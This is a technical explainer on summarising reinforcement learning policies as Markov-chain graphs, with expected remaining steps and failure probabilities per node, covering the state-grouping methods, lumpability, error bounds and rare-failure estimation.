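# Explaining reinforcement learning policies by expected remaining steps and probability of failure

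## The two numbers and how a Markov chain yields them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. In most recent systems the policy is a neural network, and a person can't get a useful idea of how the agent will behave by reading the network's weights.

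Some explanation methods summarise a policy as a small graph in which each node stands for a group of similar situations. Some of these label each node with two estimates. The remaining horizon is the expected number of steps until the task ends, and the failure probability is the chance that the agent fails. Both come from Markov chain theory, and calculating them for a small problem takes a few lines of arithmetic.

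### States, rewards and episodes

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning problem by four components: states, actions, a reward function and a transition function. A state is the information that describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in state s.

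The aim of training is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards to come. Most algorithms discount this sum. As Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the return from time t is

G = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + γ² R(t+3) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps an endless sum finite. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on.

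An episode is one run of the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) defines the length of an episode as the first time the state enters a given set of terminal states. This length is random and depends on the policy. A stochastic policy produces episodes of varying length even in a deterministic environment. The paper also restates an old result that a discounted endless task is equivalent, in expectation, to an undiscounted one that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the task has a 1% chance of stopping after each step and gives 100 rewards on average.

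An explanation needs these two numbers as well as the state's value because the value combines everything the designer put into the reward. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step and a further 10 for a failure. A state from which the agent needs exactly three safe steps has the value −3. So does a state from which the episode ends after one step with a 20% chance of failure, since −1 − 0.2 × 10 = −3. A user deciding whether to supervise the agent would want to treat these two states very differently. The remaining horizon is the undiscounted value function for a reward of one point per step, and the failure probability is the undiscounted value function for a reward of one point for entering a failure state.

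### What it means to explain a policy

Much work on explanation concerns a single decision. To explain why a car braked at a particular moment, for example, a method identifies the input features that most influenced the decision, such as the distance to the car in front. Researchers call this a local explanation; a global explanation describes the policy as a whole. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain a particular action, a particular sequence of interactions or the policy.

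Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that explaining one decision by its input features is unsuitable for a sequence of decisions. Features may explain a decision to brake, but whether braking was part of a safe manoeuvre depends on what the policy does in the states that follow. They therefore summarised a policy as a Markov chain of abstract states, so that a reader can see each decision among the transitions likely to follow it. A horizon and a failure probability condense those transitions into two numbers for each abstract state, though both are only averages over many possible futures.

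### From a policy to a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* defines it by the condition that the probability of the next move depends only on the current state. The chapter borrows the example of a frog that jumps between lily pads, where each pad has its own set of jump probabilities.

A reinforcement learning problem is not yet a Markov chain, because the next state also depends on the agent's choice. Fixing the policy removes the choice. The probability of moving from s to s′ becomes

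P(s, s′) = Σ π(a|s) p(s′|s, a), summed over all actions a.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, model a running agent in this way for environments where each action has only one possible result. If two actions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 both lead to s′, the chain moves there with probability 0.5. They then mark certain states as failure states. The model omits the reward, which matters for learning a policy but not for describing what a finished one does.

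In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto treat every episode as ending in an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and which yields zero reward. Two such states are enough here, one for success and one for failure. A Markov chain is called absorbing if every state has some route to an absorbing state.

In some tasks the run continues after a failure. For example, a simulated vehicle may leave its lane and return to it. Bacci and Parker ask only whether a run visits an unsafe state, whatever it does afterwards. The theory can still handle such tasks if we make the failure states absorbing, so that the process stops there. Kemeny and Snell (1976) describe this method in *Finite Markov Chains* as a way to study what happens before a process reaches a certain state. It doesn't change the probability of ever failing, but the horizon now ends at the first failure or at success, whichever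 comes earlier, so it may be shorter than the real episode.

The construction assumes that the agent has stopped learning, that the environment's dynamics don't change over time, and that the state contains everything that affects the next step. The last assumption often fails in practice, commonly because of time limits.

### The two equations

Both numbers follow from looking one step ahead. Write h(s) for the remaining horizon from a non-final state s. The agent takes one step in any case. If that step leads to another non-final state s′, a further h(s′) steps remain on average. If it leads to a final state, nothing remains. Hence

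h(s) = 1 + Σ P(s, s′) h(s′),

where the sum covers non-final states only. Lancaster University's *Markov chains* proves the same relation for the expected time to reach any chosen state.

For the failure probability f(s), let r(s) be the chance that the very next step ends in failure. (This r has nothing to do with the reward.) The agent either fails at once or moves to some s′ and may fail from there:

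f(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s, s′) f(s′).

With one equation per state, it is convenient to collect the values in vectors and the transitions among non-final states in a matrix P. The equations become h = 1 + Ph and f = r + Pf, in which 1 stands for a vector of ones. Moving the terms with P to the left gives the solutions

h = (I − P)⁻¹ 1 and f = (I − P)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. The same inverse serves for both.

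LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* calls this inverse the fundamental matrix N and shows that it equals the infinite sum I + P + P² + …. For non-final states s and s′, the entry of Pᵏ is the probability of being in s′ k steps after starting in s, so the entry of N is the expected number of visits to s′ before the episode ends. The sum of the row for s is the horizon. Multiplying each entry in that row by the chance of failing on the next step from that state, then adding the products, gives the failure probability, because an agent in this model can fail only once.

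The inverse of I − P exists if the agent can reach a final state from every non-final state in the matrix. The LibreTexts proof starts from the fact that the number of states is finite, so there is a number of steps m within which the process has some chance of ending from any state. Let p be the largest probability, over all starting states, that the process is still running after m steps. Then p is less than 1. The probability of still running is at most p² after 2m steps and p³ after 3m steps, so it falls to zero, and the powers of P do too. Now suppose that a vector x satisfies x = Px. Then x = Pⁿx for every n, so x must be zero. This means that the square matrix I − P sends only the zero vector to zero, so it has an inverse.

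Learned policies can violate the condition. In an environment without chance, a deterministic policy will repeat itself forever once it returns to a state it has already visited. The expected number of steps from such a state is infinite. The failure equation, however, has too many solutions. For example, a state that leads only to itself gives f = f, which any number satisfies. The rule for this case, given in the lecture notes *Classification of chains and states*, is to take the smallest non-negative solution. An agent that circles forever then has a failure probability of zero, which is correct by definition even though the agent never completes the task.

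Solving the equations directly works well for a graph small enough for a person to read. For much larger models, software called a model checker computes the same quantities.

### A worked example

An example policy has three non-final states, A, B and C. From A the agent goes to B or C, each with probability 0.5. From B it reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2. From C it stays in C or reaches the goal, each with probability 0.5.

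B always ends after one step, so h(B) = 1. For C, h(C) = 1 + 0.5 h(C), which gives h(C) = 2. From A, the agent takes one step to either B or C with equal probability, so h(A) = 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. Failure can happen only at B, where its probability is 0.2, so f(B) = 0.2 and f(C) = 0. Half the runs from A pass through B, so f(A) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The matrix N gives the same values.

| Start | Expected visits to A | Expected visits to B | Expected visits to C | Remaining horizon | Failure probability |
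|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

B has the shortest horizon of the three, one step, but also the highest risk, since one run in five from B ends in failure. C has a longer horizon and no risk of failure. A user who saw only the horizons would think B was the best state. A short horizon can mean that either the goal or a crash is near, and only the failure probability distinguishes the two.

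Conversely, two states can have the same expected number of remaining steps but different probabilities of failure. LibreTexts gives the example of a man who walks at random along a street with corners numbered 0 to 4 until he reaches his home at corner 0 or a bar at corner 4. He needs three steps on average from either corner 1 or corner 3. If reaching the bar counts as failure, his probability of failure is 1/4 from corner 1 and 3/4 from corner 3.

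Whether a short or a long horizon is better depends on the task. Sutton and Barto describe a car that has to reach the top of a hill in as few steps as possible, where a short horizon is better. They also describe a balancing task whose episode ends on failure, so the best policy postpones the end for as long as possible.

### Steps to any ending, or steps to success

Papers sometimes define the remaining steps differently. The h in the equations counts steps until any ending, whether success or failure. A user may prefer to know how long the agent takes to succeed. That time is usually averaged over successful runs only, because a failed run never reaches the goal, and a single infinite value would make the whole average infinite.

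Kemeny and Snell show how to do this without simulation. They recompute the chain's transition probabilities assuming that it ends in one chosen absorbing state. If that state is success and g(s) = 1 − f(s) is the probability of reaching it from s, each transition probability P(s, s′) becomes P(s, s′) g(s′) / g(s). A transition therefore becomes more likely if it raises the probability of success and less likely if it lowers it. In the example, g is 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C, so the probability of moving from A to B falls from 0.5 to 4/9, and that of moving from A to C rises from 0.5 to 5/9. The expected number of steps to success from A is then 1 + 4/9 × 1 + 5/9 × 2, or about 2.56, compared with 2.5 when runs that end in failure are also counted.

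The difference is small here but can be large. Pardo and colleagues describe a task in which a car stands in a queue, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one slot with probability 0.8 and causes a collision with probability 0.1. If we assume that the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of cases, the equations give a policy that always overtakes 6.5 expected steps to any ending and a failure probability of 65%. Its successful runs take ten steps on average. It would be a serious mistake to report 6.5 steps as the time this policy needs to reach the exit, because most of the short runs end in a crash. A policy that always waits needs 18 steps on average and never crashes.

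### Failure ever, or within a number of steps

In the equations, f is the probability of failing at any time before the episode ends. Bacci and Parker use a bounded version, the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps, and compute it recursively. The value is 1 in a failure state. In any other state it is 0 for k = 0, and for larger k it is the average of the value for k − 1 over the possible next states. In the example, the probability of failing from A is 0 within one step and 0.1 within two, and it stays at 0.1 for larger k. From B, it is 0.2 within one step. A warning system that used k = 1 would therefore flag B but report no risk at A.

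For some tasks, only the bounded probability of failure is useful. In the balancing task, an episode can end only in failure, so in an absorbing chain the probability of eventually failing is 1 from every state. Only the horizon is then informative, unless the failure probability is limited to the next 100 or 1,000 steps. A bounded probability needs its number of steps stated next to it, and probabilities with different bounds are not comparable.

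Success also depends on the time allowed. *R2L* (2025) trained policies to reach a destination within a time budget and found that the probability of success rose steadily with the budget from every starting position. The policies took the quickest route when little time was left, but sometimes chose longer or safer routes when they had more. The failure probability of such an agent therefore depends on both its state and its remaining time.

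### Episodes cut off by a time limit

Nearly all training and testing uses a maximum episode length, if only to stop an agent from wandering in circles. Whether reaching that maximum counts as an ending depends on the definition. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the Farama Foundation's documentation for the widely used environment library Gymnasium, distinguishes termination from truncation. An episode terminates when it reaches a terminal state of the task, such as success, failure or a fall. It is truncated when a condition outside the task stops it, and its last state is then not terminal, because the process could have continued from there.

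Older versions of the library reported termination and truncation through a single signal, "done". The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that this changed because many implementations treated the two cases alike, and that only one of four leading tutorials checked in July 2022 handled them correctly. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls treating them separately standard practice. Where to draw the line is still partly a matter of judgement. Farama Foundation guidance classes a robot's fall as termination and a robot's going out of bounds as truncation, but a safety engineer might well regard both as failures.

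In the example, if the agent starts in A and every run stops after three steps, 77.5% of runs have succeeded, 10% have failed and 12.5% are still waiting in C. Counting the unfinished runs as failures gives a failure rate of 22.5%, dropping them gives 11.4%, and counting them as not failed gives 10%. The last figure is right, but only because no run fails after reaching C. The average recorded length is 2.25 steps, below the true average of 2.5.

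Pardo and colleagues recommend a correction for learning algorithms that also fixes the horizon. When a time limit stops a run, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the state where the run stopped. In the example, this adds C's two remaining steps to 12.5% of the runs, which brings the horizon back to 2.25 + 0.125 × 2 = 2.5. The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate for C.

This applies when the time limit is just a convenience for training. If the limit belongs to the task, as in a match of fixed length, reaching it really does end the task, and Pardo and colleagues argue that the state must then include the remaining time. In their simplest example, an agent may jump once for a reward of 1 and then loses 1 for every step it stays in the game. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last moment, so the right action changes even though the agent's surroundings look the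 same at every step before the jump. Similarly, a simulated hopping robot whose input included the time leapt forward and fell near the end of its run to gain distance. If a graph leaves out the time, its nodes mix early and late visits to the same position, and the Markov condition no longer holds.

### Failure without a failure state

All of this assumes that failure is a state the agent can enter. Some recent work, such as *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, defines failure differently. Each constraint violation multiplies the weight of the future by a factor between 0 and 1, and larger violations give smaller factors. This shortens the effective horizon in the training objective but does not end the episode, so the effective horizon is not the same quantity as the number of steps in the episode.

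*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines failure by task completion. In its experiments, a run fails if its total return is below a threshold. The researchers therefore don't have to write failure criteria for every task or label every time step, but a run has no single moment of failure. Two runs can pass through the same position with different returns so far and end on opposite sides of the threshold, so a Markov chain can represent this kind of failure only if its states include the return collected so far.

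## Grouping states into a policy graph, 2016 to 2022

The equations for the horizon and the failure probability work for any finite Markov chain, but a learned policy's chain usually has far too many states for a person to read as a graph. A method therefore has to group the states, and the choice of groups affects every number on the graph.

Early explanations of neural-network policies mostly dealt with single decisions, but between 2016 and 2022 several researchers built graphs of the whole policy. The nodes in these graphs did not include a horizon or a failure probability until a 2023 version of one method, CAPS, added both.

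### Clusters of game states

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied agents that play the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes recent screen images and estimates the return of each possible action. For each game they recorded 120,000 states and the 512 numbers that the network's last hidden layer produced for each one. They then applied t-SNE, a technique that draws a map on which similar data points lie close together.

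Researchers first grouped the states by hand. They coloured a map of the states by features such as the ball's position or the submarine's oxygen level, and looked for regions with a common meaning. In Breakout, they found that the agent dug a tunnel through the left side of the brick wall and then kept the ball above the wall for as long as possible. In Seaquest, where the player should rescue divers, the agent sometimes shot at them and never explored the bottom of the screen. This kind of analysis takes a lot of work by someone who knows the game.

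The group also automated the clustering of states, first in a workshop paper, *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), which covered Breakout and Pacman. The method describes each state by its two map coordinates and the network's value estimate, then clusters the states with a variant of k-means, an algorithm that puts each point in the cluster with the nearest centre. The variant also uses the states just before and after each point, so a cluster tends to cover an unbroken stretch of play. An edge from cluster i to cluster j shows the share of departures from i that led to j.

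The researchers tried graphs with 15 to 25 clusters, because they found larger ones too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. They ranked the candidates by four criteria: how well the graph's values matched the network's, how compact the clusters were, how rarely the agent left a cluster, and how predictable its next cluster was. None of 10,000 graphs with random clusters scored better than the chosen one, although random clusters are a weak baseline.

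An edge in these graphs covers a whole stay in a cluster, which may last many steps. The method therefore also records k(i, j), the average number of steps the agent spends in i before it moves to j. Anyone who wants a horizon from such a graph has to use these durations:

h(i) = Σ P(i, j) [k(i, j) + h(j)].

Replacing k(i, j) with 1 would give the number of clusters still to visit. The researchers also left out transitions with a probability below 0.1. This makes the picture easier to read, but it would also remove a transition straight into a failure cluster if its probability were 5%.

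Zahavy and colleagues tested whether the graph could warn of poor performance. They built a graph from 100 runs and estimated its transition probabilities twice, once from the runs with the highest rewards and once from those with the lowest. In 60 further runs, they "ejected" the agent as soon as its transitions fitted the low-reward estimates better. The runs without an ejection had a higher average reward than all 60 together, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The graph carried some information about upcoming poor performance, but a rule that ejected the agent from nearly every run could also raise this average, so the gain alone doesn't show that the warnings were accurate.

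### Abstract Policy Graphs

Topin and Veloso wanted each node to contain states that the agent treats alike. Ideally, two states in the same node would have about the same distribution of actions now and at every later step. Checking this directly takes a lot of computation because it involves all possible futures. They instead used the value function, which also averages over the future and is produced by most training algorithms anyway. They reasoned that states with similar values lead to similar rewards, so the agent probably treats them similarly.

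Their algorithm works on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It describes a state by features that are either 0 or 1, such as whether the agent holds a certain item. The algorithm discards every transition whose action the current policy would not take, and sorts the rest into groups by action. It then computes the importance of each feature in each group:

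I = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁).

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states in which the feature is 0 and 1, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states in these two parts. The algorithm picks the group and feature with the largest absolute importance and splits the group by that feature. It repeats this until no importance exceeds a threshold ε.

For example, suppose that states with a certain feature have an average value of −6 and those without it −2. If each kind makes up half of the group, the importance is 4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 2. This exceeds ε = 1, the threshold in Topin and Veloso's experiments, so the algorithm splits the group. If only one state in 100 has the feature, the importance is 4 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.4, and the algorithm doesn't split the group. The graph can therefore merge rare but dangerous states with others in a larger node.

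Grouping by value can also merge states that differ in both horizon and failure probability, like the safe and risky states in the previous section that both had a value of −3. If the policy takes the same action in both, the feature that distinguishes them may have no importance.

The algorithm then counts transitions to obtain the edge probabilities. In a group of n transitions, each one adds 1/n to the probability of the edge to its next state's group. If a group has 40 transitions, of which 30 lead to group 2, 8 lead to group 3 and 2 end the episode, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05. All endings lead to a single terminal node, which is enough to calculate a horizon, but calculating a failure probability requires separate nodes for success and failure.

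Topin and Veloso tested the method on an artificial production task in which the agent makes an item from components that it must make first. Each additional item doubles the number of possible states, and the largest version had more than a billion. The number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of items, and they concluded that the graph's size depends more on how many actions the task takes than on how many states it has. The task suits the method because its states already consist of yes-or-no features, many of which don't affect the next action.

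### CAPS: graphs with labels in plain language

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) objected in *CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) that Topin and Veloso's graphs can quickly become too large with stochastic policies and bigger environments, and that their nodes have no natural-language labels. The intended readers of CAPS include people who know nothing about reinforcement learning.

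The user supplies predicates, which are statements that are true or false in any given state, such as "the car is moving fast". The user also groups them into sets of mutually exclusive statements, such as "moving fast" and "moving slow". In practice, somebody has to program this. The instructions for the code published by McCalmon and colleagues require a new class of predicates for each new environment.

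CAPS records fewer than 500 timesteps of the agent's behavior, possibly from several episodes. For each timestep, it stores the state, the action, the next state, the state's value and the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. Entropy is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread, and it is 0 when one action has probability 1. For a deterministic policy, CAPS uses the difference between the highest and lowest estimated action values instead of entropy.

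CAPS groups the data with CLTree, a clustering algorithm based on decision trees. A decision tree divides data by a series of simple tests, such as whether the speed is above a certain limit. CLTree scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones and trains a tree to separate the two. The regions that contain mostly recorded points become the clusters. Because states with similar features can still differ in action or value, CAPS includes both in the clustering. Cutting the tree at a higher level merges neighbouring clusters, so a single tree yields several graphs, from coarse to detailed.

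**Choosing the size.** To select a level of the tree, CAPS minimises the sum

mean squared value error + mean action entropy + α × number of nodes.

The value error of a node c is the difference between the average value of the recorded states in c and the estimate computed from the graph, γ Σ P(c, c′) V(c′). Here V(c′) is the average value of the states in the next node c′. The action entropy depends on how often the agent takes each action within the node. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, 0.33 if it takes one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and 0.69 if it takes two actions equally often. The constant α is the penalty for each node. With α = 0.02, for example, ten more nodes are worthwhile only if they reduce the other two terms by more than 0.2 in total.

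The balance between these terms is somewhat arbitrary, because multiplying all rewards by ten makes the value error count 100 times as much, even if the policy stays the same. The paper's formula also leaves out the reward for the current step, so in a task that costs one point per step, even a perfect graph has a value error. The score does not include the horizon or the failure probability, so a graph that shows actions and average values well may still show either of these poorly.

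CAPS counts transitions as Topin and Veloso did, but it writes the actions on the edges instead of the nodes, because a stochastic policy can take several actions from the same node. It labels each node with the predicates that hold in more than a certain share of its states. An earlier method by Hayes and Shah kept a predicate only if it held in every state in the node. For one node in a pole-balancing task, their method produced no label, while CAPS described an upright pole on a cart that moves left or right.

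CAPS joins two predicates with "and" if they are strongly correlated in the node's states and not mutually exclusive, and with "or" otherwise. It labels the nodes after clustering, so a poor choice of predicates makes the labels less useful but doesn't change the graph. The threshold can hide risks. If a condition holds in 10% of a node's states and the threshold is higher, the label omits that condition, even if all the failures happen under it.

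CAPS marks critical nodes by outlining in red the 10% of nodes with the lowest average policy entropy, because the policy is expected to be most certain of its action where the choice matters most. Entropy measures the policy's certainty rather than danger, since a policy can be certain of a wrong action.

McCalmon and colleagues illustrate the result with Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to climb a hill that is too steep for its engine. According to the graph, the agent varies its actions at the bottom of the valley until the car has enough speed to get high up the left slope. There, in a node that CAPS marks as critical, the agent usually stops accelerating, and momentum carries the car up the right slope to the goal.

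### What an average on a node conceals

If a node contains several states, any number shown on it is their average, weighted by how often the agent visits each one. Suppose a node has two states, with failure probabilities of 0% and 60%. If 90% of the visits are to the safe state and 10% to the dangerous one, the node's failure probability is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 60% = 6%. If the visits are split equally, it is 30%. A user who relies on the 6% figure while the agent is in the dangerous state underestimates the risk by a factor of ten.

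The same applies to the edges. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that counting transitions between groups estimates an average of the transition probabilities of the states in a group, weighted by how often the agent acted from each state. More data makes this estimate more precise, but it doesn't recover the probabilities for each state.

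The weights may also change during an episode. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, point out that the probability of being in a particular state within a group generally depends on time, but their grouped models use a fixed value. For example, a dangerous state might account for most of a node's visits in the first ten steps and almost none later.

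The source of the recorded transitions therefore matters. Topin and Veloso's method accepts transitions from training, when the agent was following earlier policies. Their filter removes actions that the current policy would not take, but it doesn't correct for how often the earlier policies visited each state. If these policies often reached a dangerous state that the final policy avoids, the node containing that state will show too high a risk. Similarly, a graph built from runs with random starting positions may have the wrong averages for an agent that always starts from the same place.

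### When the route into a node matters

Grouping can give wrong results even when the weights are right. Suppose that runs enter a node M equally often from nodes L and R, and that every run from L succeeds while every run from R fails. Half of the runs through M fail, so the graph gives M a failure probability of 50%. It gives L and R 50% as well, because both lead to M. This figure is a correct average for M, but the true values are 0% for L and 100% for R. The grouped process isn't Markov, because what happens after M depends on where the run came from.

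Zahavy and colleagues encountered this problem in a simple maze where the agent had to fetch a ball and return. The outward and return routes overlapped, so grouping states by position mixed the two journeys. They solved this by mirroring the coordinates of the return journey, but that fix requires knowing what is wrong with the grouping. They also stated that their graphs are not necessarily Markov.

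Topin and Veloso acknowledged making the Markov assumption and tested its effect on accuracy by predicting the agent's actions several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently correct when the environment was deterministic. In two versions with randomness, accuracy fell steadily with the number of steps but did not collapse, and they judged the assumption reasonable. These results give some support for using the assumption to predict actions, but it may not give accurate failure probabilities. In the example with L and R, if the agent took the same action in every state, every prediction of its actions would be right even though the risks shown for L and R would both be wrong.

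The overall failure rate can't reveal the problem either. If a graph counts every transition in a set of complete runs, the failure probability it gives for the start always equals the share of those runs that failed, however bad the grouping. This is because each arrival at a node has a matching departure, so the counts satisfy the equations of the grouped chain exactly.

The three-state example from the previous section, in which A leads to B or C and only B can lead to failure, illustrates this. In 100 average runs from A, the agent visits B 50 times and C 100 times. If we merge B and C into one node, it has 150 departures: 90 to the goal, 10 to failure and 50 back to itself. Solving the equations for the merged graph gives these results:

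| State | True horizon | Horizon on merged graph | True failure probability | Failure probability on merged graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

Both numbers for A are still exact, but the graph no longer shows that B is twice as risky as the start and that C is safe.

One partial remedy is to estimate each node's number from the outcomes of the runs that passed through it, without using the edge probabilities. In the example with M, this correctly gives L a failure probability of 0% and R one of 100%. M still has 50%, because its number is still an average over the states grouped in it.

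The score that CAPS uses to choose the size of the graph also gives some protection against this grouping. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, the states in L have a value of 1, while those in M have an average value of 0.5. The value error of L is therefore 0.5, which worsens the grouping's score. But the score only compares averages, so it doesn't penalise a node just because its states have very different risks.

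### Lumpability

Kemeny and Snell found exactly when grouping the states of a Markov chain produces another Markov chain, whatever the starting distribution. For every pair of groups, all states in one group must have the same probability of moving to the other group in the next step, as *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates their theorem. A chain with this property is called lumpable with respect to the grouping. *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) states the condition in terms of the transition matrix. If we divide the matrix into blocks, one for each pair of groups, all rows within a block must have the same sum.

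If the condition holds, and success and failure each have their own group, the graph gives the right horizon and failure probability for every single state. To see this for the horizon, let h(i) be the solution for group i on the graph, and assign this value to every state s in the group. In the original horizon equation for s, next states in the same group then have the same value, so we can add up their probabilities first. The equation becomes

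h(i) = 1 + Σ P(i, j) h(j),

which is the equation for the graph, so it holds. The original equations have only one solution if every state can reach an ending, so the assigned values must be the true horizons. The same argument works for the failure probability, because all members of a group have the same chance of failing on the next step. The averaging problem disappears too, as there is no longer any difference between the members to average over.

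B and C in the example don't satisfy the condition, since the chance of failing on the next step is 0.2 from B and 0 from C.

Learned policies will rarely satisfy this condition exactly. In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) study bisimulation, a closely related condition that also requires the states in a group to have the same labels, such as "failure". They note that even an infinitesimal change in one transition probability can make two equivalent states inequivalent. A neural network's action probabilities vary slightly from state to state, so an exact method could merge very few states.

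### What approximate versions guarantee

Approximate versions of these conditions allow the transition probabilities of states in the same group to differ by a small amount ε. The effect on the failure probability depends on how long the episode lasts. Two runs that start from different states in the same group can be paired so that they move to the same group whenever possible. If their transition probabilities differ by at most ε in total, the chance that they separate is at most ε at each step. The chance that they separate at any point in the episode is then at most ε times the expected number of steps, and their failure probabilities can't differ by more than that.

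Spork and colleagues give a bound of this kind for a version that ignores steps within a group. The failure probabilities then differ by at most ε times the expected number of moves between groups before the episode ends. With ε = 0.01, that is at most 3 percentage points for three expected moves and 50 points for fifty. A failure probability is therefore more trustworthy near the end of an episode than far from it.

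Michel and Siegle bound the error of the grouped model itself. They compare two ways of predicting one step. The first takes the step on the graph, then spreads each group's probability over its members by fixed weights. The second spreads the probability over the members first, then takes the step in the original chain. The largest difference between the two predictions, summed over all states, limits how much the error can grow per step. If the starting distribution is right and this difference is 0.01, the total error after 50 steps is at most 0.5. This total counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added, so the predicted probability of having failed by then is off by at most 25 percentage points.

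These are worst cases, and the real error may be far smaller. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) shows that a general bound for continuous-time processes becomes useless as the time allowed increases, because it approaches 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. The actual difference is usually much smaller.

Good groups are also hard to find. Suppose three states lead to failure with probabilities 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. With a tolerance of 0.01, the middle state is similar to both of the others, but those two are not similar to each other, so there is no single correct grouping. Exact bisimulation is easy to compute, but Spork and colleagues prove that deciding whether two states are equivalent is NP-complete for several approximate versions, so no fast general method is known. The policy graphs of 2016 to 2022 use quicker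 rules of thumb. Their thresholds and scores don't limit how much the transition probabilities may differ within a node, so they don't provide the ε that these guarantees need.

### Merging states with different successors

Recent work on training agents gives an idea of how much damage a bad grouping of states can do. *StructRL* (Nowak, 2026) builds a graph from an agent's recorded transitions and uses it to find actions that lead to the goal. In one task, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Each node in the graph stands for one combination of the agent's position, its direction, the object it carries and the state of the doors. In one set of runs, an agent that followed this graph succeeded in 95% of evaluations on average.

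Nowak then made the nodes coarser, either by leaving out the direction or by keeping only the position and the carried object. In both cases, the success rate of an agent that followed the graph fell to zero. The agent had reached the goal during training in nine runs out of ten, so the recorded transitions contained a route. But an agent facing a door and an agent facing a wall now shared a node, and moving forward has a different result for each. Along the best route, 39% of the merged nodes contained states that needed different actions when the direction was left out, and 50% did when only the position and carried object were kept.

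Nowak also proposes a check that needs only recorded data. For each node and action, it calculates the share of transitions that lead to the most common next node, then averages these shares. The result was 1 for the steps chosen using the graph in the grid world, but only 0.59 in a task where the agent pushes a ball through a maze and each node is a square of the floor. In a deterministic environment, any result below 1 means that some node contains states with different successors. In a random environment, a low result may be due to chance alone, so it is more useful to group visits to a node by the previous node and compare what happens next. In the example with L and R, this would reveal the problem.

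A graph that fails the check can still be useful. In the ball maze, Nowak used such a graph to suggest directions to the agent during training. In the seven sets of comparable runs in which the agent reached the goal, the final success rate was 100% with these suggestions and 17% without them. However, a failure probability has to be numerically accurate, unlike a suggested direction, which can help even if it is only roughly right.

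## Estimating failure when failures are rare, 2018 to 2021

Even if each node of a policy graph contains only similar states, the accuracy of its failure probability depends on the data used to estimate it. Without an exact model of the environment, that data has to come from runs of the agent, which include few failures if the agent is well trained. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers addressed this problem with neural networks that predict where an agent is likely to fail.

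### Counting failures

The simplest method, Monte Carlo estimation, is to run the agent n times and divide the number of failures by n. If the true failure probability is p, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its random error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 1% and 1,000 runs, this is about 0.3 percentage points. For p = 0.01% and the same number of runs, the standard error is about three times as large as p itself, and there is about a 90% chance that the agent won't fail at all.

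Runs without a failure still give an upper bound on p. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is about 45% for n = 5, 1% for n = 300 and 0.1% for n = 3,000. For large n it is close to 3/n. If the true probability were above the bound, the chance of at least one failure in n runs would have been more than 95%. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a carmaker for whom even one crash in 100 million miles would be too many. By the 3/n formula, the car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below that level.

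A node has less data than the agent as a whole, because only some runs visit it. If 2% of 3,000 runs pass through a node and none of them fails, the bound is based on 60 runs, which makes it 4.9%. Repeated visits within one run don't add much, since they share the same outcome. CAPS records fewer than 500 timesteps, so if an episode lasts 100 steps, the graph includes at most five runs. Even a node that all five visit without failing could have a failure probability of 45%.

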